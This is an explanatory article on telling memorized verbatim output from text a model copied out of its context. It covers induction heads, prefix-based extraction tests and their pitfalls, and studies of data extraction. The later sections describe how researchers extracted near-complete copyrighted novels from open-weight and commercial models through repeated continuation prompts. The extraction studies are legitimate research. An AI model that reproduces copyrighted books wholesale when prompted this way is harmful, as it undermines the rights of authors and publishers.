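# Did the model remember it or read it? Web search, retrieval and copied prompts as explanations for verbatim AI output

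## How a model can output existing text from its weights or from its context

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Most of their output consists of sentences that nobody has written before, but some of it matches a newspaper article, a song lyric or a page of a novel word for word, or nearly so. "Reproduced text" is a neutral name for such output, whatever caused it.

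A model can output existing text verbatim for two ordinary reasons. It may have memorized the passage, meaning that training stored it in the model's weights. Or it may have copied the passage from its context, for example because a search tool fetched it or the user pasted it in. The output looks the same either way. PPC Land, a marketing trade outlet, explained the difference in September 2026 under the heading "Two mechanisms, one word", the word being "regurgitation". The difference matters for deciding who is responsible for the copy. If the passage came from training, the questions go to whoever assembled the training data and built the model, and if a search tool fetched it, they go to whoever runs the crawler, the index and the product. Some lawsuits, including The New York Times's against OpenAI and Microsoft, involve claims of both kinds.

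### Tokens, weights and context

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model takes the sequence of tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the process repeats. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on copyright by a computer scientist and a law professor, gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably rate "time" highest after "once upon a".

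The same essay writes the model as a function f_θ that takes a sequence of j tokens and returns a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Here θ stands for the weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model responds. The j tokens are the context, all the text the model can read while answering. If a known passage appears in the output, it must have come from θ, from the j tokens, or from chance during sampling.

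During training, a program runs through a very large collection of text and, at each position, adjusts the model's weights slightly so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. When training stops, the weights stop changing. A text published after the training cut-off, the date after which no text entered the training data, cannot have affected them. Some developers offer their weights for download, and a tester can run such an open-weight model on their own machine with nothing else attached.

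Unlike the weights, the context changes with every question. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the context as a "working memory", separate from the text the model trained on. On some Claude models it holds up to a million tokens, enough for several novels.

### One news paragraph by each route

The example here is a sentence from an invented local newspaper, printed in 2021: "The county closed the Alder Street bridge on Tuesday after inspectors found a crack in the eastern pier."

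Suppose the newspaper's web page ended up in the training data. One copy might have little effect on the model, but a news agency picked the story up and three hundred websites carried it, so the model was trained on the same sequence three hundred times. Each time, training raised the probability of "inspectors" after "on Tuesday after", of "found" after "inspectors", and so on. Years later, somebody types the first eight words of the sentence into the model with every tool switched off. The most probable token at each step is the one the newspaper printed, so the model outputs the rest of the sentence from its weights.

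The eight words are the prefix, and the continuation the tester hopes to see is the suffix. Prompting a model to output memorized text in this way is called extraction, and researchers commonly count an attempt as successful when a fifty-token prefix makes the model output the next fifty tokens exactly. The output is called regurgitation, whether or not anyone was trying to elicit it. Cooper and Grimmelmann define a model as having memorized a specific piece of training data if one can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. This definition includes passages that no one has yet extracted.

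Memorization depends heavily on how often text is repeated in the training data, but also on other factors. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, summarizes several years of his own group's measurements: larger models memorize more, models memorize repeated text more, and a prompt with 500 words of the original recovers much more than a prompt with 50. Models memorize some sequences after very few repetitions, though the training data may have contained many near-identical versions that the count missed. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, offer a reason why other sequences need many copies. In the Pythia family of models, the weight changes that stored heavily duplicated sequences conflicted with the changes caused by other training text, and the models partly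 forgot the sequences. So an obscure source is some evidence against memorization, but doesn't rule it out.

How a model reproduces a stored passage is less clear. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) call the mechanism poorly understood, but they isolated small sub-networks that take part in it. Those that can start a memorized passage can also continue it, while others can only continue it. This fits the practical experience that getting a model to reproduce a passage depends heavily on giving it the right opening words.

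Suppose instead that the page never entered the training data. A user asks a chatbot with web search what happened to the Alder Street bridge. The model outputs a search request, and the surrounding software runs the search, downloads the paper's page and inserts its text into the context. The model then predicts tokens as before, but the sentence is now among its j tokens, and it outputs the sentence. Retrieval, also called "retrieval-augmented generation", "RAG" or "grounding", means fetching documents at question time and placing them in the context. If the product keeps a tool log, a record of the searches and page requests behind an answer, an investigator with access to it can see the download. To rule out retrieval in advance, a tester runs a closed-book test, in which the model has no tools, files or retrieved documents.

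A model can have the same text in both its weights and its context. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) studied which source three small models used when the two conflicted. They selected questions that a model answered correctly unaided but incorrectly when the prompt contained a confident false statement, for instance that a ridge in Antarctica lies in the Americas. Then they added a vector to the model's internal activity to switch it between recall and copying. Switching from recall to copying took a scaling factor of 3, while switching back took a factor of 30, worked at only one place in the input and made the output less fluent. The answers were short names and the prompt told the models to prefer the context, so the results are limited evidence about long passages. Still, they give no reason to expect a model to ignore a page in its context because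 the same page is in its weights.

### Copying step by step

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives the best-known account of how models copy from context. Today's language models consist of layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Through ordinary training, some attention heads become induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. An induction head depends on a simpler head in an earlier layer.

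Suppose the bridge story is in the context and the model's answer so far ends with "inspectors found a crack". The next word on the fetched page is "in".

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" writes into each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "in" on the fetched page now carries the information that "crack" preceded it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the latest token of the answer, "crack", with these records. The record at "in" matches.
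3. The head carries "in" forward and raises its probability of being the next token.
4. The sampling procedure outputs "in", which becomes the latest token, and the same steps lead on to "the".

Olsson and colleagues write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that when A appears again, the model predicts whatever followed it before. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because B and the second A share no information until the first layer moves some between positions. Single-layer models do not develop induction heads.

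The alert reader will see trouble at step 4. "The" occurs three times in the bridge sentence, so a match on one token doesn't determine what comes next. The rule above is the version for small models. In larger ones the mechanism is more complex, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but the principle survives: the model retrieves tokens by matching repeated subsequences. "In the" narrows things down where "the" alone does not. (An induction head also needs something to match, so it explains how a copy continues better than how it begins.)

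The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving the model a sequence of random tokens twice. A model can't predict a random sequence from its weights, so if it gets the second half right, it must be copying from the first. The random sequence is a control text, a text chosen because it could have reached the model by only one route. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses the same test on sequences of 128 tokens and finds 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights. Copying from context is reliable but not perfect, since these models copied less well as the distance between the two halves grew.

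Does the account hold for models of a useful size? In 2022 the evidence was strong for small models, where switching heads off showed what they did, and mostly correlational for large ones, as Olsson and colleagues point out themselves. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, have since run the causal test on four models with about seven or eight billion weights. They ranked the heads by how much each one raised the probability of copying a random token, then replaced the activity of the top heads with an average value. With 32 heads out of action, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy a literary sentence exactly. It paraphrased: "in many cases have caught myself" turned into "I have caught myself many times". Copying of nonsense tokens collapsed, while lists of ordinary English words came through unharmed, because a second set of heads copies the meaning of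 whole words. (For Pythia, one of the four models, the results were less clear-cut.)

With that second set of heads, a model can copy meanings from its context as well as tokens. Near-verbatim output can therefore come from either the weights or the context, and a few swapped words don't show that the model recalled the text from memory rather than copying it from a search result.

### What is in the context

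Anthropic counts everything in the request as context, including the instructions, every message, tool results, images, documents and tool definitions. Users tend to think of the context as what they typed. Existing text can enter it through at least seven channels.

- Search results, including whole pages that the software downloads. A browser assistant may also take in the page that is open on the screen. CNN's complaint against Perplexity of May 2026 describes an assistant that reproduced a paywalled article while the subscription prompt was still showing, as PPC Land reports.
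- Document stores. A company connects its own archive, or one it has licensed, and software picks out the passages that seem to fit the question.
- Files that the user uploads, whether or not the user has read them to the end.
- Saved chat memory. In Claude Code, a programming tool, the software loads the start of a memory file into every conversation, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, according to Anthropic.
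- Hidden instructions, usually called the system prompt. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* shows this text loading first, before anything the user writes, and remarks: "You never see it."
- The user's own excerpt. A request to continue or discuss an article often contains a good part of the article.
- The model's earlier output, since each response becomes part of the input for the next turn. A passage that comes out of the weights in one answer can come out of the context in the next.

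Several of these are invisible to the user, so a screenshot of a one-line question and a long verbatim answer doesn't show that the context contained only that question.

### What a long match rules out

People who find a long verbatim match usually argue, correctly, that it cannot be chance. The argument goes back to work by Carlini and others on GPT-2, an early model with 1.5 billion weights. They had the model generate text without any meaningful input and checked 1,800 of the results by hand against the internet. About 600 were memorized training text. Carlini calls the probability of this happening at random "astronomically low".

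Coincidence stops being a plausible explanation for a verbatim match well before the passage reaches 200 words. Suppose, for illustration, that each token had a one-in-two chance of matching by luck, which is far too generous for most prose. Fifty tokens in a row would then match about once in 10^15 attempts, and a 200-word passage, at two tokens per word, about once in 10^120.

A model could produce a long passage without having stored any particular page if the text is predictable, as with an alphabetical list of the fifty US states. To account for this, Carlini's group compared models trained on a given dataset with models trained on other data. Larger models reproduced more of the dataset only if they had been trained on it, so greater fluency alone cannot explain the matches.

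Once chance was ruled out, the empty input, not the length of the match, justified concluding that the text was in the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann draw the same conclusion when they write that extracted text must be in the model's parameters: "There is nowhere else it could be." That is correct for a bare model given a prompt that lacks the passage, but a chatbot with a search tool could also have copied the text from a search result.

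*The Files are in the Computer* describes a hypothetical "model" that simply outputs its own prompt. It can "generate" any article at any length without having memorized anything. The paper also reports a test in which GPT-4o repeated the opening monologue of a *Star Trek* series when given the text and asked to repeat it. GPT-4o did equally well with an invented control text beginning "Spice... The final seasoning". Repeating the monologue is therefore no evidence of memorization, even if the monologue is in fact in the weights. The paper counts output as extraction only if the text was not in the prompt. For today's products, that condition needs to be a little stricter. The text must not have been anywhere in the context, because the prompt that the user typed may be only a small part of it.

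### Putting odds on the two routes

Since length doesn't choose between the routes, something else has to. A short calculation shows what. Let C mean that the page was in the context when the model answered, W that it was not (so that a match has to come from the weights), and M that the output matches the page. Bayes' rule gives:

P(C | M) / P(W | M) = [P(C) / P(W)] × [P(M | C) / P(M | W)]

After we see the match, the odds that the page was in the context equal the odds before we saw it, multiplied by how many times as likely the match is with the page in the context as without it.

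Suppose a model outputs a 200-word passage exactly. As invented numbers, let the probability of this be 0.05 from the weights alone, allowing for the chance that training never stored the page, and 0.9 with the page in the context. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the exact match makes it 18 times more likely (0.9 / 0.05) that the passage came from the context than from the weights alone.

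Suppose instead that the tester is 99.9% certain that retrieval was off, and that the text could have entered the context only through retrieval. The product for the context is then 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, and the product for the weights is 0.999 × 0.05 = 0.04995. The odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of the weights, although the output and the model are the same.

| Probability, before the match, that the page was in the context | Odds after the match |
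|---|---|
| 50% | 18 to 1 for the context |
| 10% | 2 to 1 for the context |
| about 5.3% | even |
| 1% | 5.5 to 1 for the weights |
| 0.1% | about 55 to 1 for the weights |

With these figures, a tester has to be about 95% sure that the page was absent before the match favours the weights as the source. The search icon staying unlit may or may not justify that much confidence.

A longer match is not in itself evidence that the text came from the weights, and it could weaken the memorization claim. If a 400-word match were equivalent to two such matches in a row, its probability would be 0.0025 from the weights and 0.81 from the context. Starting from even odds, the odds in favour of the context would rise from 18:1 to 324:1. The real probability of recall is probably higher than 0.0025, since each correct sentence lengthens the prefix for the next one and longer prefixes recover more text.

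The odds concern whether the page was in the context. Odds of 18 to 1 that it was are not odds of 18 to 1 against memorization, because a model can have the same page in both its weights and its context. In that case, the output is poor evidence for or against memorization.

An investigator can change either factor in the formula. The choice of text changes the second, because it affects how likely the model is to produce a match from its weights alone. That probability is practically zero for an article that was published after the training cut-off and quotes nothing older. For a famous, often reprinted passage it may come close to 0.9, and a match then barely helps to distinguish memory from context. Tool logs and closed-book tests change the first factor. The cleanest test uses an open-weight model on a disconnected machine, with no files, memory or hidden instructions. This closes five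 of the seven channels, leaving only the user's excerpt and the model's own earlier output.

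## When the prompt already contains the answer

Even an offline model can take text from its prompt. Researchers looking for memorized text usually give the model the beginning of that text as a cue. Sometimes the cue also contains the answer, or enough of a pattern for the model to work it out, and a successful extraction is then weaker evidence of memorization than it seems.

### The prefix test

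The usual extraction test pairs a 50-token prefix with a 50-token suffix, but the lengths vary. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) used 32 tokens for each in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) describes a version with two scores. The first is the share of exact matches. The second, Rouge-L, takes the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both the output and the true suffix, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the true suffix.

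The test assumes that the prompt doesn't contain the suffix, which is usually true for a news story. But one of the passages that Prashanth and colleagues list as extracted from Pythia consists of the numbers from 181 to 202. The model could have produced the second half by counting, whether or not it had stored the page. Repeated text is even easier to produce without memorization, because induction heads can copy it from the prefix.

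### A song with a chorus

Suppose a song has a 30-token chorus. A model is given a prefix containing the chorus and the first 20 tokens of the second verse. It then correctly outputs the 50-token suffix, which contains the next 20 tokens of the verse and the chorus again. The model could have copied the chorus from the prefix, so the output is evidence of recall for at most the 20 verse tokens.

Only 20 tokens can count as evidence of recall. The prompt contained the other 30, and the model could have copied them even if the song had never been in its training data. They are not evidence against memorization either. In general, if r of the n tokens in the suffix repeat a run of tokens from the prefix, n − r tokens can count. (One could argue for 21 here, as nothing in the prompt shows that the verse ends at that point.)

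The score needs the same correction:

| Output | Uncorrected score | Score on the new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Verse and chorus correct | 50 of 50 | 20 of 20 |
| First 8 tokens of the verse correct, then the chorus | 38 of 50 | 8 of 20 |
| Verse wrong, chorus correct | 30 of 50 | 0 of 20 |

An exact-match test rejects the output in the last row. With exact matching, then, a chorus inflates the amount of recalled text but doesn't produce a hit out of nothing, unless the whole suffix is chorus. Rouge-L is more easily fooled. It gives the last output 0.6, although the model has shown no knowledge of the song beyond what the tester typed in. (Small words and stock phrases would add a few chance matches, which is a separate problem.)

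Some researchers calculate the probability that the model assigns to the true suffix instead of generating text. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) count a 32-token suffix as exposed if its log-probability is above −16, an average probability of about 0.61 per token. Because the threshold applies to the sum, high probabilities on tokens that the model can copy can offset low probabilities on tokens that it doesn't know. At the same average, the threshold for a 50-token suffix would be −25. Suppose that each of the 30 chorus tokens has a probability of 0.99. Their log-probabilities add up to about −0.3, which leaves −24.7 for the 20 verse tokens. The suffix would therefore pass with an average probability of about 0.29 on the verse tokens, less than half of 0.61, although they are the only ones that show whether the model remembers the song.

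Longer prefixes may make the problem worse. Satvaty and colleagues tested 50,000 passages drawn at random, without filtering, from web text. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 318 passages passed the threshold in at least one of three conditions when the prefix had 32 tokens, and 858 did when it had 128. A longer prefix identifies the passage more precisely, but it also has more room for words that recur in the suffix, and these totals don't separate the two effects.

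### Medical abbreviations

Subtraction deals with repeated tokens but helps little when the suffix follows from the prefix without repeating it. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives an example from Pythia 6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights, trained on a public dataset called the Pile. The prompt is a fragment of a list of abbreviations, "normal; AST: aspartate aminotransferase (i.e. SGOT:". AST is an enzyme that doctors measure in blood tests, and SGOT is its older name. The model continued with "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase); ALT: alanine aminotransferase (i.e. SGPT: serum glutamic".

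This sequence occurs only once in the Pile, and a copy of the model saved before training reached it produced the same continuation, word for word, from the same prompt. The researchers could test this because Pythia's developers kept the order of the training data fixed and saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at many points during training. The continuation therefore cannot have been a memory of that text, even though the later model had memorized it after a single exposure by the usual definition.

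The output's format came from the prompt: an abbreviation, its full name, then the older abbreviation and its full name in brackets. The rest is general medical knowledge, such as what SGOT stands for and that ALT tends to follow AST in these lists, which is also in the weights from other texts. The checkpoint therefore rules out memory of this passage, but not the weights as a source. The overlap correction would have missed the problem almost completely, because little apart from "aminotransferase" and "i.e." occurs in both halves.

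The Stanford AI Lab concludes that anyone claiming a model memorized a text needs to consider what the model would output if it had never been trained on that text.

### Text planted during training

The blog post summarizes *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), which set up this counterfactual deliberately. Huang, Yang and Potts took Pythia checkpoints and trained two copies of each a little further on the same data, except that they replaced some of one copy's data with planted passages. They collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from news, Wikipedia, novels, program code and scientific papers, all published after the Pile was complete, and checked that none shared more than 50 characters in a row with it. They also shuffled the tokens of each passage to get a version with almost no predictable structure.

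To score the model, they prompted it with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from a planted passage. They excluded any prompt that already contained the first eight tokens of the continuation, because the model could have copied them from the prompt.

To measure the effect of a single exposure, Huang and colleagues planted a passage in the first batch only, trained for 200 steps and tested the model every 10 steps. (A batch is the set of passages the training program processes before each update to the weights.) With 128 passages in the batch, the 6.9B model at its best reproduced about 12 tokens in a row, give or take 3.7, compared with about 5 for the shuffled versions. The number fell as the batch grew, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. The experiment also used much shorter passages than the original training and about twice the learning rate, both of which make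 memorization easier. So 12 tokens is a generous estimate, and it is still far short of the 32 or 50 that a prefix test requires.

The researchers conclude that a model with fewer than 6.9 billion weights is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage after one exposure. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of today's commercial models, which are much larger. Size clearly matters, because a model with 2.8 billion weights memorized longer stretches after 20 exposures than one with 160 million did after 40.

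But Pythia does reproduce some sequences that are very rare in its training data. Huang and colleagues estimated how often the sequences in a sample of extracted text occurred in the Pile. About 6% turned up less than once in five million training examples. The researchers went through these by hand and found four explanations:

- Templates (54%). The prompt usually supplies the variable part. In one case it contained the name of a software component, and the model wrapped that name in the standard lines of code for reading and setting it.
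- Variants (21%). The text has near-copies with other spacing, punctuation or wording, and a count of exact strings misses them. The example is a psalm with verse numbers.
- Induction (17%). The text is an ordered series of numbers or repeats itself.
- Composition (8%). The text combines common pieces by a rule that the prompt makes clear. The medical abbreviations belong here.

Only the variants look like memorized text in the ordinary sense. The other three groups make up 79% of these rare cases, and in them the prompt accounts for much of the output.

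A model could have guessed some of the tokens even in a passage it has memorized. In a test with the 160-million-weight model, the copy never trained on the planted passages still predicted about a quarter of 2,000 memorized tokens correctly. If the same share applied to lyrics, about five of the song's 20 new tokens would be no evidence of recall either. The share may well be higher for a bigger model.

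### How much extracted text follows from its prefix

The planted passages show that the problem exists. Prashanth and colleagues give figures on its size, using all the 64-token sequences from the Pile whose second half Pythia models reproduced from the first. They sorted the sequences into three categories. "Recitation" covers anything with at least six copies in the training data. "Reconstruction" covers text that the model can rebuild from a pattern, because it repeats a short unit or counts upwards in regular steps. "Recollection" covers the rest.

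| Category | Model with 70 million weights | Model with 6.9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 362,550 (88.1%) | 1,416,014 (84.3%) |
| Reconstruction | 30,430 (7.4%) | 53,968 (3.2%) |
| Recollection | 18,468 (4.5%) | 210,314 (12.5%) |

The number of reconstructed sequences less than doubled while the model grew almost a hundredfold. Prashanth and colleagues take this to mean that the smallest models can already continue simple patterns nearly as well as the largest. (For the largest model, with 12 billion weights, the paper prints a share of 4.10%. Its own counts, 55,114 out of 1,871,216, give 2.9%.)

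The figure of about 3% for this leak is almost certainly too low, because the rules for reconstruction are narrow and the paper presents them as examples rather than a full list of patterns. For example, a biblical census ("from the tribe of Levi 12,000, from the tribe of Issachar 12,000") counts as recitation because the Pile has seven copies of it, even though the refrain is already in the prefix. The recollection category has the same problem. One of its examples is code that defines a function called "mode_custom_5" and then an identical one called "mode_custom_6". Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that recollected code consists largely of such templates.

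Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, replaced the three categories with two. A "guess" is an extracted sequence whose suffix mostly follows from the prefix, and everything else is "recall". To the earlier rules for patterns they added word-overlap scores, with a cut-off chosen so that the prefix constrains about half of the suffix. They tested the division by training small neural networks to identify a sequence's category from the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. On the hardest category, the networks' F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs to 100) was 64.7 with the old scheme and 89.0 with the new one. Fewer categories are easier to tell apart, but the new scheme also beat the best four-way scheme after a correction for this. Guessed sequences depended more on the model's lower layers, and sequences with near-repetitions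 showed diagonal stripes in the attention weights there, as they should if the model is copying from earlier in the text. These results are good evidence that the categories reflect real differences inside the model.

### A filter for repetitive suffixes

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss family of open models, describes a simpler precaution. The developers planted passages from Project Gutenberg books in the training data, up to 128 times each. They also used "goldfish loss", a training method that skips some tokens so that the model can't learn a passage in one piece. They tested the models on suffixes of 500 tokens. The average Rouge-L score stayed near 0.18, the level for unrelated books, no matter how often a passage had been repeated. Only 22 of 10,672 sequences scored 0.7 or more, all of them from canonical works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The training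 data also contained other versions of these works many times.

Some of the raised scores came from tables, recipe lists and contents pages. The developers call these "false positives", because the model had learned the template and not the text. They filter them out with the type-token ratio, the number of different tokens in the true suffix divided by the number of all its tokens. "To be or not to be" has four different words out of six, a ratio of 0.67. The suffixes in one of the tests averaged about 0.54, or 270 different tokens out of 500. At or below 0.4, which means no more than 200 different tokens, the suffixes were mostly structured lists. (The cut-off suits this length only, since a shorter text has less occasion to repeat itself.)

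The ratio measures repetition only within the suffix, not between the suffix and the prefix. If a 500-token suffix of ordinary prose exactly repeated its 500-token prefix, the ratio would be about 0.54 and the passage would stay in the test, even though the prompt contained every token of the answer.

The song gets past most of these safeguards. Its suffix contains the chorus only once, so a filter of the *Apertus* type would probably not catch it. The eight-token rule of Huang and colleagues wouldn't either, because the suffix opens with new words from the verse. The overlap rule of Dentan and colleagues probably would, because 60% of the suffix appears in the prefix, but it would then class the whole passage as a guess and discard the 20 tokens that do show recall. That loss hardly matters in a study of millions of sequences, but a dispute about one song requires counting the tokens one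 by one.

### Copilot and the code already on the screen

In all these tests, researchers chose the prompts. GitHub (2021) instead studied ordinary use of a model. Its Copilot tool suggests code while a programmer types, and nearly 300 employees had used it in an internal trial. The study covered 453,780 suggestions of Python code from 396 "user weeks", meaning weeks in which one person used the tool for Python.

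An automatic filter kept every Copilot suggestion that shared a sequence of at least 60 "words" with the training code. This is about six lines, because brackets and punctuation marks counted as words. If a match extended back into code the user had already typed, that part counted towards the 60. GitHub's reason was that Copilot might have helped to write the earlier code as well. This is reasonable for finding copied code in the finished file, but it can overstate recall, as the uncorrected song score does. If a user has typed 50 words of a well-known snippet and Copilot adds the last 10, the result counts as a 60-word match, although only those 10 words can be evidence of memory.

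The filter left 473 suggestions. Removing near-repeats of the same case reduced them to 185. Sorting by hand removed another 144, which were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or code that nearly everybody would write the same way. GitHub classed the remaining 41 as recitations, about one every ten user weeks (95% confidence interval: 7 to 13 weeks).

The typed code inflates this rate by an uncertain amount, though probably a small one, since most of the interesting matches were well above 60 words and sorting by hand removed the obvious patterns. GitHub published the matching part of each suggestion, so an outsider could repeat the count with a stricter rule.

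The 41 cases also have features that point to memory. All of them matched at least ten different files of public code, and 35 matched more than a hundred. Most came near the beginning of a file, where there was little code to copy from. GitHub (2023) later also reported that suggestions are more likely to match public code when the file is empty or nearly empty. In the clearest case from the trial, Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. The whole suggestion counts as evidence of recall because the user had not typed any of it.

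## Books reproduced by open-weight and commercial models

To get a whole novel from a model, a tester can type in one line of it and let the model produce the rest. The prompt then contains almost none of the answer, so the problems with prefixes mostly disappear, but the model could still have retrieved the book's text from another source. This is easy to check for a model on the tester's own machine but harder for a commercial model, which researchers usually reach through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to a company's servers.

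### Open-weight models with no tools

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models.

A downloaded model cannot look anything up unless other software runs the search, and Cooper and colleagues ran the models without such software. In their main test, they generated no text and calculated p, the chance that a model would continue the first half of a 100-token passage with exactly the second half. It is the product of the probabilities of those last 50 tokens. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. Reaching that threshold takes an average probability of about 87% per token, compared with 61% in the test by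 Satvaty and colleagues. The researchers repeated the measurement every ten characters through the whole book. "Coverage" is the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one extracted second half.

The table shows coverage at two stricter thresholds for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta.

| Model | Harry Potter, p at least 1% | Harry Potter, p at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 1% |
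|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

All three models had both books in their training data, so a book's presence there is weak evidence that a model has memorized it. Averages hide how much memorization varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but at the 0.1% threshold its coverage of Harry Potter was about 96.3%. For most of the 200 books, this method found almost no memorization in most of the models.

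Cooper and colleagues also ran two controls. The first tested Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data contained no whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only four short passages passed the threshold, all of them famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had evidently learned them from other sources. So even a match that comes from the weights doesn't show that the model trained on the book being tested.

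The second control tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the training cut-off, including the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold, even with 800-token prefixes. The most probable of the other passages had a roughly one in ten quadrillion chance of being generated. This also answers much of the worry that prefixes give away their suffixes, because if ordinary prose were that predictable from the preceding pages, some of the unseen novel should have passed too.

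### The whole of Harry Potter from six tokens

High coverage doesn't mean that a model can recite a book, because the model was given a 50-token cue from the real text for each 50-token piece. A user would already need half the book to recover the rest this way.

Cooper and colleagues therefore tried a continuous run with Llama 3.1 70B. They prompted it with six tokens, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it generate 50 tokens at a time with beam search, a deterministic procedure that follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The context held at most 3,000 tokens. Once it was full, the oldest tokens dropped out, and from then on it contained only the model's own output, apart from chapter headings that the researchers inserted. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they replaced the stop signal with the next heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE".

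The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect word-for-word match, and most of the differences were in formatting.

On a disconnected machine, the text could have come only from the model's weights, the user's excerpt or the model's own earlier output. The excerpt was six tokens long, and the model had itself generated any book text in its earlier output, so the rest of the book, apart from chapter headings, must have come from the weights. Anyone with the same model, software and hardware can repeat the run because it involves no random choices. Cooper and colleagues point out that this is an extreme case. Most of the books they tested would not be reproduced this way.

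### Four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, extended the experiment to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They ran it by API from mid-August to mid-September 2025. They could send prompts and read answers but had no access to the weights or token probabilities.

Each attempt had two phases. In the first, the researchers gave the model a short piece of the book's opening, typically part of its first sentence or two, and asked it to continue the text exactly. They then compared the answer with the rest of the opening. If a single run of matching words covered at least 60% of that held-back text, they began the second phase, in which they repeatedly asked the model to continue. They stopped when the model refused, when it produced a phrase such as "THE END", when the server returned an error or when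 they reached a set number of requests. Gemini and Grok complied from the start, while Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first.

The researchers supplied no text from the book except its opening. As the run went on, the context filled with the model's earlier answers, which were text from the novel if they were correct. As with Llama, this doesn't spoil the test, because the model had to produce each passage before that passage could appear in its context.

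### Near-verbatim recall

Exact matching is too strict for a text of 80,000 words, where one changed quotation mark would count as failure. Ahmed and colleagues instead use a score they call near-verbatim recall. After evening out punctuation and capital letters, a program finds blocks of words that are identical in the book and the output and come in the same order. It then goes through the blocks twice:

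1. It merges neighbouring blocks if no more than two words separate them in either text and the two gaps differ by at most one word. Then it discards every block with fewer than 20 matching words.
2. It merges the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, if the gaps differ by at most three. Then it discards every block with fewer than 100 matching words.

Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words in the blocks that are left, divided by the number of words in the book.

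Suppose a model tries to reproduce a 2,000-word story and the program finds four matching blocks. Each gap between them is the same length in the model's output as in the story.

| Block | Matching words | Words before the next block |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 |
| B | 15 | 6 |
| C | 40 | 30 |
| D | 80 | – |

The first pass merges A and B into a block of 75 words. Without the merge, the program would have discarded B as too short. It keeps C and D because each has more than 20 words. The second pass merges the 75-word block with C, which makes 115 words. The program discards D because it is too far away to merge and too short to keep on its own. The score is 115 / 2,000, or 5.75%, although the model matched 195 words.

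The score is cautious. Block D adds nothing to it, even though the block is about twice as long as the 50 tokens, or roughly 38 words, that count as a success in the usual prefix test. The score also misses passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order. The method uses two passes because a single strict filter would discard long passages broken up by trivial differences, while a single lenient merge might join chance matches of common words.

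### What came out

For the first Harry Potter book, the results were:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

(A detailed table in the appendix has slightly lower scores for the same book: 92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%.)

The figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorized, because Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each model and usually report its best run. GPT-4.1 scored low mostly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. It reproduced more in further runs that started from the first sentence of each chapter, but those runs also gave it more of the book's text.

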